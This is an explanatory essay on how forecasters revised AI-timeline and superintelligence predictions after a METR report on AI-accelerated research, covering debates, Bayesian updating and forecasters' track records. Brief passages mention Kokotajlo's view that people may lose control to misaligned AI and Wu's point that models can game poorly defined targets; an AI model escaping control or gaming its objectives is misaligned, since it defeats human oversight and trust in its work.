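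Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which appears to refer to work in general, a broader event than the automation of AI research. The two forecasts are still consistent, since a constant 5% chance each year gives about 14% after three years and reaches 50% in mid-2040. Kokotajlo's figure requires a chance of at least 28% a year until the end of 2028. On these numbers, Kokotajlo thinks the yearly chance is unusually high for the next two years, while Erdil could think it stays about the same over the ten years after that.

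The main disagreement is about the software-only singularity. Erdil stresses that in that scenario the supply of real data, like the supply of chips, would be roughly fixed. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that a feedback loop under those limits would be strong enough to deliver, say, ten years of progress in six months.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and if not, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot, though he is less sure of that. This acceleration would fairly quickly remove today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something. This is his answer to the worry about fixed data, since an AI that learned quickly from any experience would need less data.

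Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both accepted a 75% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast for superintelligence would then require a two-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion follows in time, while Erdil's 15% would require only a one-in-five chance. METR's report mostly concerns the chance that AI research is automated. Davidson did revise his estimate of the chance that an explosion follows, but only moderately. Erdil could therefore accept everything METR found and barely change his forecast.

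Patel opened by saying Kokotajlo believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. This is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo made in his opening remarks, where he gave only slightly better than even odds of automated research in 2027 and said the acceleration would come after that.

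For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that their odds are not hugely different and that a 20% chance would already call for a serious plan, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also disagree about how future AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

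### Other forecasts of slower progress

In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion "anytime soon". He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

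As a simple model of his estimate, suppose each unit of progress lets AI add a fraction *g* of a unit, which in turn adds *g*², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *g*) units, and the loop sustains itself only if *g* reaches 1. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, so progress with AI would be 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as people could manage alone.

METR's central figures imply about 1.8x from AI, or a *g* of 0.44. That is two to four times Naam's estimate, but *g* would still have to more than double for the loop to sustain itself. At the bottom of METR's range, AI supplies about 1.24x and *g* is 0.19, which is within Naam's estimate. His conclusion could therefore hold even if his estimate is too low. However, the model treats *g* as fixed, and people who expect an explosion think it will rise as AI takes over more of the research.

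Naam did not soften his view after the report. In the November comparison of task horizons, he also called it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence while saying that AI would soon double its pace. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about almost everything else here, but also wants more people to see that evidence and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay, is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks the answer may matter less than people suppose, because the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

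FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, argued before METR's report that a takeoff driven by AI research would take much longer than in the scenario. One reason was that Anthropic, which seemed to be the laboratory most focused on speeding up its own research, was also the most likely to slow down for safety. Google, the other candidate for such a takeoff, seemed too large, slow-moving and regulated. The point about Anthropic does not conflict with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. The argument about Google looks weaker since the company's recent return to the frontier.

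Few sceptics have committed to a date. One exception is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post whose author wanted to make public predictions that could prove wrong. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. If METR is right that the pace has doubled mostly because of AI, many people would say the first prediction has already failed. The author could answer that AI which helps human researchers is not yet improving itself, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough to allow either reading.

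### Patel's replies to his critics

Patel's essay predicting superintelligence by 2030 drew many objections, and he answered some of them on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that he was not seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel accepted most of Jim's premise. He thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and he has argued for a year and a half that its inability to learn on the job makes it less useful.

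Patel's forecast relies on AI being good at one narrow thing, AI research. GPT-6 is also narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos, yet it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Patel expects AIs that do AI research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would be general in the way that people are.

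This answers Jim, since an AI can be a poor office assistant and still speed up AI research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power, so an outside user's experience is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies.

In his reply to Jim, Patel describes about six years of progress in one, since GPT-3 came out in 2020, but he does not show that this compression will happen. In Greenblatt's formula, a sixfold pace requires researchers to work about 50 times as fast if experiment compute stays on trend. The original six years also included an enormous increase in training compute, which no company could repeat in twelve months. Patel assumes that software alone can produce that much progress, which is what Erdil doubts.

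Cindy Wu made a more technical objection on X. She argued that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve it, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy concepts into targets that a model cannot game. That work takes data and training environments, and mistakes are difficult to fix later. Wu thought Patel had skipped the hard part by saying that AI would automate the data.

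Patel answered that AI research already has good metrics. In pretraining, researchers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is also what they are trying to improve. Other tests would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that better learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

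On data, he cited a study he had done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The public data sets had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so an automated researcher might be able to do it too.

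The study is good evidence against the view that better data always requires outside experts. But it covers only pretraining, and Wu had also asked about environments, which matter most in reinforcement learning. It also does little to address Tadepalli's concern that a TED-AI might need data from surgery or management that filtering cannot supply. Erdil expects AI to beat all video games next year but still puts full automation in 2040, so he evidently does not consider success at that test strong evidence that full automation is near.

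### How far one report should move a forecaster

Some scepticism depends less on METR's evidence than on the forecaster's prior. The philosopher Dan Williams defends a "responsible" scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). A sceptic of this kind accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years. Such events are rare, so the evidence that one is coming has to be very strong. Williams also concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them are only about the speed and scale of the change.

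Under Bayes' rule, how much a forecaster should revise depends on where they started. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if AI is already making Anthropic's research much faster, and a 15% chance if not. The report then multiplies the odds that the speed-up is real by four. Suppose also that a SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is real, and a 10% chance if it is not.

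| Forecaster | Speed-up is real: before | After | SAR by end of 2027: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already expected a speed-up | 90% | 97% | 46% | 49% |
| Did not expect one | 20% | 50% | 18% | 30% |
| Did not expect one, and thinks METR could easily have reported the same without one | 20% | 27% | 18% | 21% |

Someone in Mowshowitz's position moves by three percentage points, while someone who had not expected a speed-up moves by twelve. Both are reasoning correctly, even though they still disagree afterwards.

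The forecaster in the last row gives METR a 40% chance of reporting the same thing without a real speed-up, so the odds rise only 1.5-fold. nostalgebraist supports this view by noting that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about twofold, at different times. If reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did.

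A similar dispute followed METR's 24 November report on OpenAI's pretraining, which showed a sudden improvement starting around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not insist that this explanation is right, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it. On a chart, two years of human research taking effect at once looks much like a burst of AI-driven progress.

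Because of the redactions, readers have to guess how likely METR was to report what it did under each explanation. Whether they choose a ratio of four or 1.5 therefore depends largely on how much they trust METR.

No forecaster in the table ends above 50%, because that is the assumed chance of a SAR even if the speed-up is certainly real. To go from 18% to well over half, a forecaster must also change their mind about what the speed-up will lead to. The AI Futures Project offers a reason to do so, since half of its simulated histories with a 1.7x speed-up in November reach a SAR by February 2027. But those histories come from the project's own model, so people who trust METR but distrust the model should revise much less.

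Even a forecaster who starts at 2% would reach 57% after three reports that each multiplied the odds by four. That figure assumes the reports are independent, but most of November's evidence came from one company.

### Whether people reacted only to alarming news

Tadepalli calls the revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's report, people posted that the results made them feel physically ill. More reassuring evidence, such as OpenAI's staff survey and Google's return to the frontier, did not prompt a similar shift toward later dates.

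If Tadepalli is right, the forecasts would drift earlier regardless of what was happening. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of superintelligence by a given date and reads four equally strong reports. Two should double the odds and two should halve them, which leaves the forecast at 20%. A forecaster who updates only on the two alarming reports ends at 50%.

But this argument works only if the reports are equally strong, and METR spent more than two months with Anthropic's internal data. OpenAI's survey compared new models with an older one that was already useful, and several explanations for Google's return are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If METR's report multiplies the odds by four and the two reassuring items each cut them by a fifth, a forecaster who starts at 20% and counts all three should still move to 39%.

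Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project both moved their medians later for most of 2025, which is also evidence that they do not generally ignore good news.

The criticism of the reaction's speed is more convincing. The project published its new forecast five days after METR's report, when few people had examined the other explanations. Tadepalli's point about experiment compute, Naam's comparison of task lengths and gw's account of Spud all came later. The project's next update will show whether such evidence can move its dates back.

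## How earlier forecasts fared, and what crowds of forecasters expect

How far METR's report should move a forecaster depends on what they believed before it, so it helps to know whose earlier forecasts have been reliable. Twelve days before the report, Todd compared a range of AI forecasts with 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were the only group that tended to overestimate it, and Todd thought they did so only slightly.

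### Todd's scoring

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too. Two of the questions are about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark for competitive programming.

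| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Todd | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On course in October |
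| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies | Todd | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Possibly too high |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

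Todd's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was far too low, yet it was well above the average for all three groups on the panel. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, because when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and scores that seem stuck near zero may be about to climb rapidly.

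The time-horizon forecasts suggest that the panel made the first mistake too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run average. The more recent doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's answer. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

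The same experts expected models to reach eight hours around 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would require the doubling time to lengthen to about three years. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they did not check their two answers against each other.

Mathematics produced the largest error. The more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed expected the milestone to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less extreme forecast. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic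 Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

#### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by early September and judged only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year.

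The two assessments disagree less than they seem to. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction may have been about a year too early for his own company. That fits Todd's rule, although the prediction was about code in general.

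Todd's rule is not much help with superintelligence. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Anthropic officially forecast in March 2025 that "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, the rule gives a date anywhere between early 2027 and about September 2030, a range that would include almost every forecast revised in November.

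#### How much the scores can bear

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection gives a milder result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecast was eight points higher than Todd's for a year later. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They underestimated scores on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a hacking benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

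Older records are mixed as well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that their forecasts had been "just right" overall. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that forecasters in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants underestimated language models' scores on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters did worse than experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate across the tournament's 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, many of them on other subjects, so the superforecasters' weakness seems to be particular to AI.

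Eighteen months is also a short period for judging forecasts, and the questions overlap. Five independent forecasts that each had an even chance of being too low would all be too low about 3% of the time, but if one trend determined all five, this would happen half the time. Most of Todd's questions depend on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so the misses are closer to a single miss than to several independent ones.

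Forecasters also did better on AI's wider effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. The record therefore supports moving forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will transform the economy.

### Cotra's two forecasts

In her January forecasts for 2026, Ajeya Cotra was too cautious about a benchmark but not about automation. By March, she had already abandoned her median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of the year.

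*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a repost of Cotra's review, gives firmer evidence for that change than METR's imprecise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's test suite contained 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

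Cotra also doubted that the measure would still be meaningful at that length. Teams routinely divide up projects that would take one person months, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might keep a project of any size going. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

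In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some with shorter timelines than Cotra's, thought this was a bit high. In March Cotra kept the figure at about 10%, despite having more than quadrupled the time-horizon forecast.

Less than a month of the year remains, and Anthropic's most important training work still depended on people in October, so full automation looks very unlikely to arrive in time. Cotra gave it a 10% chance, so its failure to arrive would count very little against that forecast. Anyone who had raised the 10% to, say, 50% because of the benchmark surprise would have done worse.

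### Why benchmark skill says little about dating superintelligence

Forecasting a benchmark score a year ahead mostly means choosing a trend and extending it. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive also requires deciding what level of ability would be enough, whether the trend leads there, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Two people who both predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly could still disagree by a decade about superintelligence, because the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to get data from surgery or how much research is limited by the compute available for experiments.

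No forecaster has a track record on when superintelligence will arrive, and 2027 may not do much to establish one. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year and another gives it 10%. Its arrival would favour the first forecaster by five to one, but its absence would favour the second by only 1.8 to one (90% to 50%).

Experts have also predicted such changes far too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Simon had helped build a program that proved theorems in logic, so he had good reason to expect progress on formal problems, but he wrongly extended that expectation to all work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI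 would outperform them within five years. Image recognition improved greatly, but AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as a miss.

These failures show that a forecaster can be right about the next task a machine will master without knowing when machines will master the rest. The November forecasts could still be right, since Simon had nothing like today's measurements to extrapolate.

### What platforms, markets and panels expected

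The latest documented values for the main crowd forecasts all predate 5 November. They show what these crowds expected before METR's report and how far some had already shifted, but not whether the report affected the forecasts.

The longest record comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Users predict when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a model that a company kept secret would not count. The system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on academic and programming tests, and control a robot that assembles a model car. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests and doesn't require the robot.

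| Forecast | When collected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, Metaculus | February 2025 | April 2030 |
| General AI, Metaculus | February 2026 | April 2033 |
| General AI, Metaculus | June 2026 | February 2033 |
| General AI, Metaculus | Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 |

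The median forecast date for general AI moved three years later over the course of a year, then more than two years earlier within a few months. 80,000 Hours describes the same swing among AI experts, whose timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026. The summer's change is hard to attribute to one cause, because new models, the companies' reports of faster research and the autumn's mathematical results could each explain part of it. It would be just as hard to attribute a later change to METR's report, because Patel's essay, Christiano's interview and METR's report on OpenAI all came out in the three weeks after it.

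The medians do not fit together well, either. On a third question, users expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, and the middle half of the distribution ran from eight months to almost ten years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the numbers are better read as different groups' answers to different questions than as a single schedule.

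In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will we get AGI before 2028* put the chance at 15%. The market resolves to yes if someone creates and publicly announces, before 1 January 2028, a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a system is fairly close to a TED-AI, and the AI Futures Project put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The two forecasts were made six months apart, so some of the gap reflects news in between rather than disagreement.

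#### The expert panel's date of 2050

LEAP's experts were much more cautious. In the spring survey, their median year for AGI was 2050, and superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires less skill than that of a TED-AI.

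But the 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance of AGI before 2039, which makes the unconditional chance about 20%.

The question also asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and they might take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* identifies a related problem in a different question, which asked what share of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid". The published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid,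 should have answered 25%, even though their probability of rapid progress was zero.

Even allowing for the wording, the experts' dates are decades later than the November forecasters'. The researchers' 2054 date for an open mathematics problem is a reason not to defer to them too readily, though we can't infer from an error on one milestone how large the error on another will be.

#### An earlier forecast of acceleration

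The crowd forecast closest to what METR measured in November 2026 comes from METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as it had from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought progress in post-training was more likely to speed up than growth in physical computing power.

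Doubling the pace at Anthropic might not be enough. If progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier six years, doubling it would give the required threefold pace, but that pace would have to last until almost the end of 2028.

The survey also asked participants to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters then raised their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration to 18%, but the experts' estimate hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups therefore still thought it unlikely. METR cautioned that results from so few people were only suggestive. Repeating the question would measure the effect of the November report better than a new date for AGI, because the question is directly about the pace of progress.
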